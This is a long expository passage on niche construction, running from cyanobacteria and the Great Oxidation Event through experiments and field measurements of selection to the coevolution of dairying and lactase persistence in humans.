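The acid that *Paenibacillus* releases can kill a culture in a day. Cyanobacteria also release a waste product, the oxygen from photosynthesis, and it changed the atmosphere of the whole planet. Before them, the air contained almost no oxygen. Sumner (2024), in *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations*, ranks this oxygenation as the most extensive chemical change that microbes are known to have made to a planet's surface.

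### Taking electrons from water

Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. The carbon has to gain electrons, so the cell needs an electron donor, a substance that gives them up. According to *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (2025), the first photosynthetic organisms probably used hydrogen gas, and later ones used dissolved iron and then water. Bacteria that use donors other than water produce no oxygen, so biologists call them anoxygenic. Their growth depends on a supply of hydrogen, iron or sulphide, much of which comes from volcanoes and hot springs.

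Cyanobacteria take electrons from water, which almost never runs out where they live. The overall reaction is

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂,

where CH₂O stands for sugar. The cell uses the electrons and hydrogen from the water and releases the oxygen.

Water gives up its electrons much less readily than iron or sulphide, and splitting it requires an extra piece of machinery, photosystem II. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, note that anoxygenic bacteria still dominate places with light but no oxygen, perhaps because their electron donors are easier to use. Some cyanobacteria can even shut down photosystem II when sulphide is present and take electrons from the sulphide instead.

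This switch comes close to the experiment on the heart's noise, because it separates the electrons from the oxygen. The cells keep photosynthesising without making oxygen, which suggests that they benefit from splitting water because it supplies electrons, which they use to get energy and grow. Sulphide also interferes with water-splitting, so the switch may be partly forced. But oxygen can harm cyanobacteria. Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, point out that it poisons nitrogenase, the enzyme that lets some of them use nitrogen from the air.

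### Dating the rise of oxygen

Geologists call the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air the Great Oxidation Event. The clearest evidence comes from sulphur, which has several isotopes of different mass. Most processes sort isotopes by mass, but ultraviolet light acting on volcanic sulphur gases in oxygen-free air leaves a different pattern. Rocks from before the event preserve this pattern, and later rocks almost entirely lack it. Kasting and Ji calculate that it should disappear once oxygen exceeds a hundred-thousandth of its present level, because nearly all the sulphur then ends up as sulphate and the different products mix. Others put the threshold ten times lower, and models of the chemistry still don't reproduce the size of the signal. The pattern is therefore better evidence that oxygen rose than of how much there was.

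Other rocks support the same conclusion. Older river sediments contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that oxygen destroys. Sandstones and shales reddened by rust become common only later. Large iron deposits on the sea floor become rare after the event, as we would expect if oxygen stopped dissolved iron from travelling through the ocean.

Heard, Ostrander and colleagues (2025), in *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*, place the transition between roughly 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago. In one South African sequence, the sulphur pattern fades about 2.32 billion years ago. But *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* (2018) found that it disappeared at different times in South Africa, North America and Australia, and suggested that weathering had carried sulphur from old rocks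 into younger sediments. Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, found that this recycling had almost no detectable effect worldwide. If they are right, the pattern probably disappeared and returned repeatedly because the air's oxygen actually rose and fell.

Oxygen then seems to have overshot its later level. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) describes a rise to between 1 and 40 per cent of the present level, followed by an apparent collapse before 2.06 billion years ago. In the usual picture, which Mrnjavac, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2024) give in *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth*, oxygen then stayed at around 1 per cent of the modern level for about two billion years. Estimates for parts of that period still differ a thousandfold.

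### Oxygen before the Great Oxidation Event

Cyanobacteria could have produced oxygen for a long time without much of it staying in the air. When dead cells decay, the reaction above runs backwards and uses up the oxygen, unless sediment buries the carbon first. Hydrogen and other volcanic gases, methane from microbes, and dissolved iron also consume oxygen. Kasting and Ji describe a model of methane-rich early air in which an oxygen molecule near the surface lasted less than an hour. They picture "oxygen oases", patches of productive water or microbial mat whose oxygen drifted downwind in plumes and faded.

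Researchers dispute how long this went on. Chromium and molybdenum in ancient rocks suggest some oxygen production by 3.0 billion years ago. Kasting and Ji think production reached geochemically significant amounts about 2.7 billion years ago, when nitrogen, carbon and sulphur isotopes changed. ELSI, the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo, describes two studies from 2007 that found signs of a temporary "whiff" of oxygen in Australian shale 2.5 billion years old.

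Molecular clocks, which estimate the age of a lineage from the genetic differences between its living members, give a wider range. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* (2025) places the first oxygen-producing cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago, while *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* cites estimates that the ability to split water is more than 3.5 billion years old. The oldest stromatolites, which are layered mounds, are about that old. Cyanobacteria build most of the stromatolites that form today, but other microbes can build them too, and some may not be biological.

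The view that cyanobacteria were producing oxygen some 300 million years before it built up in the air is fairly well supported, since several chemical elements changed together. A gap of a billion years is possible, but that estimate depends heavily on how researchers calibrate their molecular clocks.

Many explanations for the delay focus on sinks, the processes that remove oxygen. In these accounts, the sinks weakened as hydrogen escaped to space, volcanic gases changed, and cooling hot springs released less iron, until oxygen was produced faster than it was removed. Olejarz and colleagues object that these explanations often assume cyanobacteria were already abundant. If anoxygenic bacteria outcompeted them, there may have been too few cyanobacteria to raise oxygen levels.

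### Competition for phosphate

Their model follows five quantities. Anoxygenic bacteria, x₁, need both iron, y₁, and phosphate, y₂. Cyanobacteria, x₂, need only phosphate, and they produce oxygen, z. Leaving out a small trickle of migrants from elsewhere, the equations are

dx₁/dt = x₁y₁y₂ − x₁

dx₂/dt = cx₂y₂ − x₂

dy₁/dt = f₁ − y₁ − x₁y₁y₂ − y₁z

dy₂/dt = f₂ − y₂ − x₁y₁y₂ − x₂y₂

dz/dt = ax₂y₂ − bz − y₁z.

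The units make the other constants equal to 1. The remaining letters have new meanings here:

- f₁ and f₂ are the rates at which the planet supplies iron and phosphate.
- c is how fast cyanobacteria reproduce for a given amount of phosphate.
- a is how much oxygen they make as they grow.
- b is how quickly sinks other than iron remove that oxygen.

"Iron" can also stand for hydrogen or sulphide.

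Suppose there are no cyanobacteria at first. The anoxygenic bacteria multiply until births balance deaths, which happens when y₁y₂ = 1. They use iron and phosphate at the same rate, so the difference between what remains of each equals the difference in supply: y₁ − y₂ = f₁ − f₂. A few cyanobacteria arriving now will increase if cy₂ is greater than 1, meaning that their rivals have left enough phosphate. Combining these conditions, cyanobacteria can invade when

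f₁ − f₂ < c − 1/c.

The takeover therefore starts when the older bacteria run short of iron before they use up the phosphate. Neither a nor b appears in the condition, so oxygen plays no part in starting the takeover. In one of the paper's examples, where c is 10 and f₂ is 80, cyanobacteria can invade once f₁ falls below 89.9.

#### What the oxygen adds

Oxygen matters once cyanobacteria are common, because it rusts the iron that their rivals need. They then keep the anoxygenic bacteria out if

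a(cf₂ − 1) > (b + c)(f₁ − c).

With a at 10 and b at 100, this requires f₁ to be below 82.6. Between 82.6 and 89.9 the two groups coexist, so oxygen rises gradually as the iron supply falls. If b is 80 instead, established cyanobacteria can persist at any f₁ below 98.8, but they can't invade until it drops below 89.9. The change is then sudden, and it is hard to reverse because the iron supply would have to rise above 98.8 before the older bacteria could return.

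Setting a to zero shows how much the rusting contributes, because cyanobacteria then grow as before but release no oxygen. They still invade when f₁ is 89.9, but they can't exclude their rivals until it falls below 10. When f₁ is 80, they get only about an eighth of the phosphate that the bacteria use, compared with all of it when a is 10 and b is 100.

The model doesn't include poisoning, since neither group's death rate depends on oxygen. So cyanobacteria didn't need to poison their rivals to take over, though poisoning may have helped. Depriving their rivals of iron would have been enough, and even that wasn't necessary at the start.

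The result also makes it less likely that sinks alone explain the event. More oxygen production or weaker sinks can trigger the takeover only if enough cyanobacteria keep arriving from refuges, such as lakes with little iron. Otherwise the cyanobacteria are too scarce for their oxygen to matter. Olejarz and colleagues think, plausibly, that a cooling mantle reduced the iron supply while emerging continents increased the phosphate. But the model doesn't use measured rates, so it can't date the change. It also assumes, based on where the two groups live today, that anoxygenic bacteria had the advantage wherever electron donors were plentiful.

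### How other bacteria responded

Oxygen was a hazard to other organisms, but also an opportunity, because cells can get much more energy from food by combining it with oxygen. Adrián Davín and colleagues (2025) tried to determine when bacteria began to do this. According to Beckwith's *Oxygen metabolism in bacteria arose before Earth's Great Oxidation Event*, they built a family tree from 1,007 genomes, inferred which genes the ancestors had, and used a machine-learning model trained on living bacteria to predict which ancestors were aerobic, meaning they used oxygen.

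According to ScienceAlert, the team identified more than 80 changes from anaerobic to aerobic life, most of them after oxygen had risen. Aerobic lineages also diversified faster than anaerobic ones from then on. But at least three lineages seem to have used oxygen earlier, the first almost 900 million years before that rise. That lineage was probably ancestral to cyanobacteria, which would mean that the ancestors of cyanobacteria used oxygen before they could make it.

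The method makes the early cases more persuasive than the late ones. According to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's release *Molecular clock analysis shows bacteria used oxygen long before widespread photosynthesis*, the researchers calibrated their clock with the Great Oxidation Event, assuming that most aerobic branches were no older than the event unless the data indicated otherwise. This assumption partly produces the cluster of later transitions, whereas the three early ones appeared in spite of it. The greater diversification of aerobes is a less direct result of the assumption, but it still depends on the same dated tree.

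It is not clear where the early aerobes got their oxygen. Khedkar, in *Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth's Oxygen Boom*, reports the suggestion that sunlight split water without help from life. Kasting and Ji put the surface level of such oxygen at around a hundred-billionth of the present level, which seems very little to live on. Some organism may already have been making oxygen, in which case either biological water-splitting is older than this tree implies or the early aerobes are younger.

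### Was there a mass extinction?

Popular accounts often describe the event as a catastrophe. Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life* attributes a mass extinction of anaerobic bacteria to it and quotes the geochemist Simon Poulton, who says only that "you could argue" it was the biggest poisoning event in Earth's history.

Oxygen surely killed many cells that had no defence against it, but there is no direct evidence that it killed off most species. Bacteria rarely leave identifiable fossils, and we can learn little about lineages that died out completely from a family tree built from the genomes of living species. For the same reasons, nobody can rule out a large extinction.

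Indirect evidence suggests that the rise of oxygen did not come close to ending all life, because anaerobes still had plenty of places to live. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* (2026) concludes that the event did not produce persistently oxygenated oceans and that life responded slowly. Heard and colleagues measured vanadium isotopes in shales between 2.32 and 2.26 billion years old and found that oxygenated sea floor had expanded, but probably only in shallow water. Some anaerobes seem to have originated around this time. *Phylogenomic Evidence for the Origin of Obligate Anaerobic Anammox Bacteria* (2022) dates one group, which gets its energy from ammonium, to about 2.1 billion years ago.

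The model of Olejarz and colleagues suggests a smaller loss. Anoxygenic bacteria would have become much rarer in sunlit water as oxygen reacted with the iron they relied on, but they would have survived wherever electron donors remained. This would have greatly changed which microbes were common, but it need not have eliminated many species.

### What selection favoured

Oxygen easily meets the first two criteria for niche construction, because cyanobacteria transformed the air and surface waters, and the oxygen changed which bacteria did best there. It very probably meets the third as well, because other bacteria evolved in response. The exact timing of the 80 or so transitions to oxygen-based metabolism is uncertain, but its spread is hard to explain without the oxygen. This is the largest evolutionary response among the cases so far, although researchers can reconstruct it only from living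 descendants.

Selection favoured splitting water because it supplied electrons. Oxygen was a by-product, so there was selection of oxygen production but not selection for it. In the model, *a* doesn't appear in the equation for the growth of cyanobacteria, so two strains that differed only in how much oxygen they made would grow equally fast, even while their oxygen drove out the competitors of both.

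Atmospheric oxygen presents a commons problem on a global scale. In *Macroevolution of ecosystem engineering, niche construction and diversity* (2008), Erwin treats oxygen as the model case of a good that no organism can be kept from using and that one user hardly depletes for the next. Because all living things share the air, a single cell receives practically none of any benefit, and the organisms that share the rest are practically unrelated.

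Microbial mats might be an exception. Neighbouring cells in a mat are often close relatives, and oxygen that lingered there could have deprived nearby rivals of iron. This could have slightly strengthened selection for water-splitting, and the model can't rule it out because it has no spatial structure. But a cell releases about one molecule of oxygen for every carbon atom it turns into sugar, so it can't easily make more oxygen without making more sugar. The benefit of the sugar is enough to explain why the trait spread.

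Selection favoured ways of coping with the oxygen in both cyanobacteria and other bacteria. Cyanobacteria that use nitrogen from the air, for instance, have to protect their nitrogenase from the oxygen they make. Such defences are recipient traits, and they can be adaptations to oxygen even though the release of oxygen was a by-product.

The size of an environmental effect is therefore a poor guide to whether selection favoured it. A beaver dam floods only one stretch of a valley, yet it shows strong signs of selection for damming. Oxygen rose at least a thousandfold, from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to 1 per cent or more, but there is no sign of selection for raising it. A cell gained the same electrons whether the oxygen it released disappeared from the air within the hour or stayed there for thousands of years.

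## Experiments and field measurements of selection in altered environments

Researchers cannot rerun the rise of oxygen without cyanobacteria, but they can stop a beetle larva from altering its food, or let bacteria evolve for a thousand generations in liquid that the bacteria keep changing. Such experiments can show whether an alteration affects fitness. A few also show evolution in response to the alteration, which the third test for niche construction requires.

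### Dung beetles and their brood balls

A female *Onthophagus* beetle buries a ball of dung and lays a single egg in it. The ball is the larva's only food until adulthood, and much of it is cellulose and other hard-to-digest plant material. The larva chews the dung, defecates into the ball and eats the mixture again, which spreads microbes it acquired from its mother.

Schwab, Casasa and Moczek (2017), in *Evidence of developmental niche construction in dung beetles*, stopped these changes from building up. They put day-old larvae of three species into artificial brood balls and moved some of them to fresh dung every 48 hours. They lifted the others out for three seconds and put them back in the same dung. Near their peak weight, larvae that kept their dung were heavier than larvae that were moved, by about 25 per cent in *O. taurus* and 16 per cent in *O. gazella*. *O. sagittarius* showed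 a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Each group in these comparisons had between 31 and 41 larvae. Moving had no detectable effect on survival or on how soon the larvae pupated, but *O. gazella* females that had kept their dung as larvae later made more and larger brood balls for their own young.

The larvae clearly alter their dung, and in at least two species they benefit from doing so. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the beetles pass the first two tests, but the evidence for the second is weaker. That test requires the alteration to change which inherited variants do best, and the experiment compared treatments rather than variants. If fresh dung stunted every larva equally, average fitness would fall but selection would stay the same.

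McConnell and Rohner (2025), in *Environmental modifications of dung beetle larvae shape their growth and life history*, tested whether *O. gazella*, which they call *Digitonthophagus gazella*, benefits from dung that another larva has already modified. They washed the eggs to remove the mother's microbes and placed them in four kinds of brood ball: fresh, left empty in an incubator for eight days, occupied for eight days by a larva of the same species, and occupied for eight days by a larva of a different species. Of 217 eggs, 161 hatched.

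Larvae in dung previously occupied by their own species took 4.9 days longer to become adults than larvae in fresh dung. But larvae in dung that had stood empty took 5.5 days longer, so the dung's ageing alone could explain the delay. At seven days old, larvae in dung previously occupied by the other species were heavier than those in dung previously occupied by their own, the opposite of what we would expect if each species prepared dung to suit its own needs.

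The two experiments are compatible because the first interrupted a larva's own work, while the second gave a larva the results of another larva's work. Each ball normally holds one larva, so there is usually no later occupant for its changes to help. The newer result also strengthens the older one. If dung gets worse with age, the larvae that Schwab and colleagues kept moving had the better food and still grew less.

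### Yeast that attracts flies, and fish in tanks

Yeast that lives on fruit has to reach new fruit before the old fruit rots away, and flies can carry it there. Buser and colleagues (2014) compared strains of baker's yeast that differ in how strongly they attract the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* to the fruit they grow on. *Separate and combined Hanseniaspora uvarum and Metschnikowia pulcherrima metabolic volatiles are attractive* reports that flies carried a more attractive strain further than a less attractive one, both in the laboratory and in a vineyard. Flies that lived with the attractive strain also laid more eggs. This example passes the second test more convincingly than the beetles do, because the altered fruit affects which yeast variants spread.

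It is less clear why the yeast attracts flies. The attractive compounds come from the yeast's metabolism, so the smell could have begun as a by-product and become useful later. Evidence that attractive strains travel further today doesn't show whether it did. Laland and colleagues list this work among the clear demonstrations of evolutionary feedback, but that overstates the findings. The work measured how far yeast travelled and how many eggs flies laid, and the strains could differ in both without either species evolving.

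Matthews and colleagues (2016) studied feedback between generations of sticklebacks, a group of small fish. Adults changed the ecosystems of their tanks, and Laland and colleagues report that these changes affected which juveniles did best in a later generation. This passes the second test and is also a case of ecological inheritance. The third test remains open because a change in juvenile fitness is not yet an evolutionary response.

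### Measuring selection in the wild

Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020), in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, asked more generally whether selection from constructed environments differs from selection by the rest of the environment. The question came out of a dispute over niche construction theory. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) brought together an advocate of the theory and several sceptics. According to *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* (Laland, 2019), the sceptics questioned whether organisms alter their environments systematically, and whether anyone could test this.

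The test uses selection gradients. For a trait such as the leg length of nestlings, the selection gradient is the slope of fitness against that trait when other measured traits stay constant. Biologists estimate it by fitting

w = 1 + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

to measurements of wild animals or plants. Here w is an individual's fitness divided by the population average, each z is a trait measured in standard deviations from its mean, and each β is a selection gradient. If β for leg length is 0.2, a nestling with legs one standard deviation longer than average, and otherwise average, has an expected relative fitness of 1.2. A negative gradient means that shorter legs do better. Other traits have to stay constant because long-legged nestlings may also be heavier, and their weight could be what keeps them alive.

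Clark and colleagues predicted that constructed sources of selection would produce selection gradients that are smaller and vary less between years and places. Nests, for example, shield eggs and chicks from changes in the weather, so selection on chicks should depend less on whether a spring is cold or warm.

#### Sorting the sources

The researchers used gradients from earlier compilations and further field studies, leaving out sexual selection. Two of them then classified each gradient by the main source of selection on the trait. They usually accepted the source that the original study named. If it named none, they sometimes inferred one from related research, and they dropped the trait if they could not do so confidently.

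A source of selection counted as constructed if organisms had made or chosen it and kept it within a limited range. Nests, burrows, webs and pupal cases could qualify, as could a consistent preference for certain flowers or prey. The builder could belong to another species, so a mite in a bird's nest also lives in a constructed environment. Sources that organisms affected weakly or not at all, such as climate, counted as unconstructed. A mixed category covered sources with clear elements of both.

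The table shows how many gradients fell into each category, without borderline cases.

| Comparison | Unconstructed | Mixed | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between years | 488 gradients, 18 studies | 443 gradients, 11 studies | 48 gradients, 3 studies |
| Between places | 102 gradients, 9 studies | 68 gradients, 2 studies | 71 gradients, 2 studies |
| Strength (pooled) | 594 gradients, 26 studies | 451 gradients, 12 studies | 119 gradients, 5 studies |

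Clark and colleagues had very few purely constructed gradients, so they relied mainly on comparing unconstructed sources with mixed and constructed sources combined.

#### Steadier selection from year to year

Gradients from different years differ partly because of sampling error. The researchers estimated this part from each gradient's published standard error and compared the remaining variance, σ². If σ is 0.1, gradients from two randomly chosen years differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 0.11, apart from sampling error.

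Selection varied much less between years in the combined category. The 99 per cent credible intervals for the two variances (the ranges that very probably contain the true values, given the model) did not overlap. The difference remained when the researchers counted only physical structures as constructed, when they analysed birds separately from other groups, and when they used only studies that had measured both kinds of source. The last check makes it less likely that the difference comes from the choice of species or from how particular teams worked.

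The result is weaker evidence about purely constructed sources, because nine tenths of the gradients in the combined category were mixed and the 48 constructed ones came from three species. If more construction means steadier selection, mixed sources should also fall between the other two categories. Clark and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it.

The evidence on how selection varies between places is weaker. Selection varied somewhat less in the combined category, but the pattern reversed when the researchers used only studies with both kinds of source. Few studies met that condition, so the reversal may mean little. To test how much the small sample mattered, the researchers repeatedly reduced the data on years to the size of the data on places. The difference between categories disappeared in 28 per cent of these trials.

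#### Weaker selection

Selection was also weaker in the combined category, although the estimates partly overlapped. The difference was larger between purely constructed and unconstructed sources, with mixed sources in between. It grew slightly when the researchers left out traits related to the timing of life events such as breeding. Selection on these traits tends to be weak, and the unconstructed category contained more of them.

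This finding partly overlaps with the one about variation. Clark and colleagues measured strength as the average size of the gradients, ignoring sign, and this average depends on how widely the gradients are spread. If the gradients are normally distributed around zero, their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so halving the spread also halves the apparent strength. The constructed gradients were small and often fluctuated around zero, so "weaker" and "less variable" probably describe much the same pattern.

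#### Did the sorting shape the result?

The two coders had not published on niche construction, and they classified the gradients without seeing their values. Their agreement was 0.91 for the data on years and 0.95 for the data on places, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They are therefore unlikely to have fitted the categories to the prediction, but the outcome could have affected the classification before the coders received it.

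The biologists who ran the original studies knew their results when they named the source of selection. Someone who finds that selection on a trait reverses from one year to the next will naturally look for a cause that also changes, such as rainfall. If this happened often, variable gradients would tend to end up in the unconstructed category however carefully the coders worked. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have misidentified some sources. To test the effect of errors, they misclassified a random tenth of the data 1,000 times, and in 98 per cent of the trials the 95 per cent intervals for variation between years did not overlap. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the categories, but the test doesn't address errors biased in one direction.

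The definition of a constructed source also favours steady sources. The coders classed a source as constructed only if organisms regulated it consistently, and as unconstructed if several species altered it in conflicting ways, so an alteration that varied wildly from year to year could hardly qualify. The analysis therefore shows mainly that selection is steadier where organisms keep conditions steady. That is worth confirming, but we learn little from it about by-products such as seabird guano, which the birds do not regulate.

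#### Would standard theory predict the same?

If birds build nests because nests protect their young from the cold, cold should exert less selection on young birds in nests. Clark and colleagues base their predictions on this kind of reasoning, assuming that earlier selection shaped the behaviour that regulates the environment. They trace the idea to Bogert, who suggested in 1949 that reptiles' behaviour could shield them from selection. Their results count against the view that constructed environments are no different from others, but do not favour niche construction theory over the idea that nests are extended phenotypes.

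Niche construction theory also predicts that selection may become stronger when organisms alter their surroundings in a new way. Only eight selection gradients came from such cases, too few to test the prediction. Showing both that regulation weakens selection and that novelty strengthens it would be more informative than showing either alone.

The analysis also provides little evidence about why organisms construct, since it covers traits such as nestlings' leg length and yields no predictions about nest-building itself. However, the difference from unconstructed sources of selection was slightly larger when a species had constructed the source itself than when another species had. We would expect this if construction evolved to benefit the constructor, but the margin is small, and Clark and colleagues describe their whole analysis as provisional.

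### Bacteria that had to survive their own viruses

Bacteria alter their surroundings and evolve quickly enough for researchers to observe both in the laboratory. Houpt, Hernandez and Turner (2026), in *Mutations in filamentous bacteriophages spark eco-evolutionary feedbacks in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, grew 16 populations of *P. aeruginosa* for 1,000 generations. They expected crowded populations to change the liquid they grew in more, and so to adapt more to those changes. To test this, they started eight populations each day at a density 23 times higher than the other eight, but transferred about the same total number of cells in both groups.

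At intervals, the researchers took liquid from each population and filtered out the cells. They then grew the original strain and the population's final descendants in a mixture of this liquid and fresh medium. Liquid from 15 of the 16 populations, taken at one or more points in the experiment, inhibited the original strain, but the descendants grew about as well with it as without it. The descendants had adapted to something the populations themselves had added, and they grew less well than their ancestor in the medium they had supposedly been adapting to.

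The inhibitor was a virus. The original strain carried the genomes of two viruses in its DNA, where a repressor gene kept them mostly inactive. Mutations that disabled the repressor made infected cells produce large numbers of viruses, which slowed the growth of other cells. Filtering the viruses out of liquid from four populations removed the inhibition, and adding viruses to liquid from the original strain caused a similar amount of inhibition.

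The virus attaches to the pilus, a hair-like structure on the cell. In all 15 populations where the overactive virus appeared, more than half of the bacteria at the end had mutations in pilus genes. The one population without the virus had no such mutations. The mutations also left the bacteria unable to crawl across surfaces and made them resistant to another virus that uses the pilus.

This passes the third test about as clearly as any experiment could. The response was similar at both densities, contrary to the prediction. An acid or a toxin becomes more concentrated when more cells release it, as in the bacteria that kill themselves by acidifying their medium, but a virus can multiply from a small initial amount.

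The trait that evolved was resistance, a recipient trait. The mutations that made the viruses overactive did not take over among the bacteria, and every final population still carried the original, quiet versions of both viral genomes. In most populations the overactive virus was undetectable by the end, probably because so few cells remained that it could infect. It is also debatable whether the bacteria constructed anything. The mutations helped the virus spread at its hosts' expense, so we could equally describe the experiment as bacteria evolving resistance to a parasite that came from their own DNA. *Spatial structure* (2026), a review of microbial communities, notes that many researchers reserve the term "niche construction" for traits that evolved to alter the environment in ways that benefit their bearers.

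### When the constructing trait itself evolves

Callahan, Fukami and Fisher (2014), in *Rapid evolution of adaptive niche construction in experimental microbial populations*, looked for a trait of this narrower kind. They let several populations of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, adapt to a new environment and checked over time whether the bacteria had begun to alter it in ways that raised their competitive fitness. Such alterations appeared within about 100 generations and were universal after about 400.

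This happened even though the researchers frequently reset the environment and greatly reduced its spatial structure. In models of construction, both changes usually weaken selection for a shared improvement. The result suggests that constructing traits can evolve more easily than those models imply, at least in microbes.

But the experiment does not fully separate selection for the alteration from selection of it. Most of the fitness effect came from the evolved strains doing badly in an environment altered by the ancestral strain, so they had come to depend on their own changes to the environment. A strain this dependent would have struggled while it was rare and the ancestor's changes dominated. The dependence therefore probably developed after the new alteration had become common. The first constructors may have spread because of a trait that sped up their growth and altered the medium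 only as a by-product, and later evolved to need the altered medium.

The reason for the change is clearer in burying beetles, which turn a small dead animal into a nest on which their larvae feed, and normally stay to care for the young. Duarte and colleagues (2021) removed the parents before the larvae hatched in some laboratory populations. After 13 generations, parents in these populations prepared the carcass faster than parents in populations where care continued as normal. Because preparing the nest was the only care these parents could give, this is good evidence that selection acted on preparation through the nest's effect on the larvae.

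Only two of these experiments show the constructing trait itself evolving. In one, a new form of construction appeared in bacteria, and in the other, an existing form became faster in beetles. Evolution in other traits is easier to find. Resistance spread in 15 populations in a single experiment, and Houpt and colleagues note that microbes in evolution experiments often adapt to changes they have made themselves. This difference may be partly due to what biologists choose to study. Schwab and colleagues point out that much of the research concerns structures such as termite mounds and birds' nests, which function in much the same way throughout a species. Without inherited differences in how individuals build, researchers cannot measure selection on building, even if selection strongly favoured it in the past.

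## Human farming, culture and genes

Burying beetles took 13 generations to evolve faster nest preparation, but a person can learn to milk a goat from a neighbour in a few days, improve the method and teach it to others. People don't need a gene for herding, ploughing or draining marshes. These practices can spread within a lifetime, improve over generations and last as long as somebody passes them on.

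Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012), in *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, use "cultural niche construction" for learned traits that alter the environment in which other traits, genetic or learned, evolve. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* gives the example of cars, which created a market for better rubber tyres. *Not by Selection Alone* explains the wider idea of gene-culture coevolution, in which genes and culture are two inheritance systems that each affect how the other changes.

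In the two-locus example, construction starts suddenly. That is much more realistic for a learned practice than for an allele, so human genes may lag far behind human habits.

### Milk before the mutation

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, including most people, make far less of it after weaning. In many Europeans and South Asians, a single DNA change, from the base C to the base T, keeps lactase production high into adulthood. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* places this change about 14,000 bases from the lactase gene. One copy is enough to make someone "lactase persistent", meaning able to digest lactose as an adult. Other mutations nearby have the same effect in parts of Africa and the Middle East, where they arose independently.

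Without lactase, lactose reaches the large intestine, where bacteria ferment it. This can cause bloating and diarrhoea, though many people drink milk without trouble.

Evidence now suggests that dairying began before the lactase persistence allele spread. According to the advocate of niche construction theory among Scott-Phillips and colleagues, biologists long believed the reverse, that people took up dairying because they could already digest milk. Pots from north-western Anatolia held milk in the seventh millennium BC. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) cites ancient DNA in which the allele was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. It reached appreciable frequencies in Europe only by about 2000 BC. Supporters and critics of niche construction theory both accept this order, though they describe the causes differently.

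The earliest carriers are hard to date because DNA decay often turns C into T, the same change as the mutation. Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026), in *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, rechecked a Ukrainian individual from about 4000 BC, previously reported as the oldest carrier. They found the allele in only one DNA fragment, which could be an error. The oldest carrier they confirmed lived in what is now the Czech Republic between 3000 and 2000 BC. If the earlier cases are mistaken, people were dairying for even longer before the allele appeared.

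### Did more milk mean stronger selection?

If dairying drove the allele's spread, we might expect the strongest selection where people used the most milk. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2022) tested this using 6,899 fat residues from pottery at 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Pots absorb fat from food cooked or stored in them, and carbon isotopes distinguish the milk fat of cattle, sheep and goats from other animal fat.

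Milk use was widespread almost from the start of farming in Europe, when hardly any adults could digest lactose, and it then rose and fell differently in each region. The usual account had assumed that it started low and grew. In Britain it was high at first and gradually declined. Central Europe, where earlier modelling had placed the origin of selection for the allele that lets adults digest lactose, used less milk than the regions to its south-east, west and north. Neolithic pots from Greece contained almost no trace of milk.

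The researchers also tracked the allele in DNA from 1,786 prehistoric people in Europe and Asia. Its overall rise fits selection of 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation. If selection raises an allele's odds by 1.4 per cent each generation, its frequency can climb from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent in 200 generations, or roughly 5,600 years.

They then compared a model in which selection was equally strong at all times and places with one in which it was stronger where more of the fat in the pots came from milk. The second model explained the allele's spread no better than the first. Simulations showed that the method could have detected a link even if the record of milk use was moderately noisy, so a lack of data probably isn't the reason. A more serious problem is that the pots preserve fat but not lactose. Cheese and yoghurt contain less lactose than fresh milk, so people with plenty of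 milk fat in their pots may have consumed little lactose.

Modern health records support a similar conclusion. Among about 333,000 British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, 91.9 per cent of those without the allele drank cow's milk, compared with 93.3 per cent of those with two copies. The allele had no meaningful effect on mortality, number of children, vitamin D or bone density, though carriers were very slightly heavier. But these people had enough food and modern medicine, so the allele could still have mattered a great deal in prehistory.

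### Famine, disease and calories

Evershed and colleagues suggest that the ability to digest milk mattered most when people were already starving or ill. Milk-induced diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving. When harvests failed, people may have turned to fresh milk after running out of other food, and those who could not digest it would have died more often. Infectious disease could have had a steadier effect, because the diarrhoea would have worsened dehydration in the sick.

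To test these ideas, the researchers used more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate how densely people settled and how sharply populations rose and fell. They also used animal bones to estimate how much people relied on wild animals. The table shows how much more probable the DNA data were if selection varied with each measure than if it stayed constant.

| Measure that selection follows | What it stands in for | Probability of the DNA data, compared with constant selection |
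|---|---|---|
| Milk fat in pots | Milk use | No higher |
| Share of wild animals | Food shortage, or disease from animals | 34 times higher |
| Settlement density | Exposure to disease | 284 times higher |
| Population fluctuations | Famine | 689 times higher |

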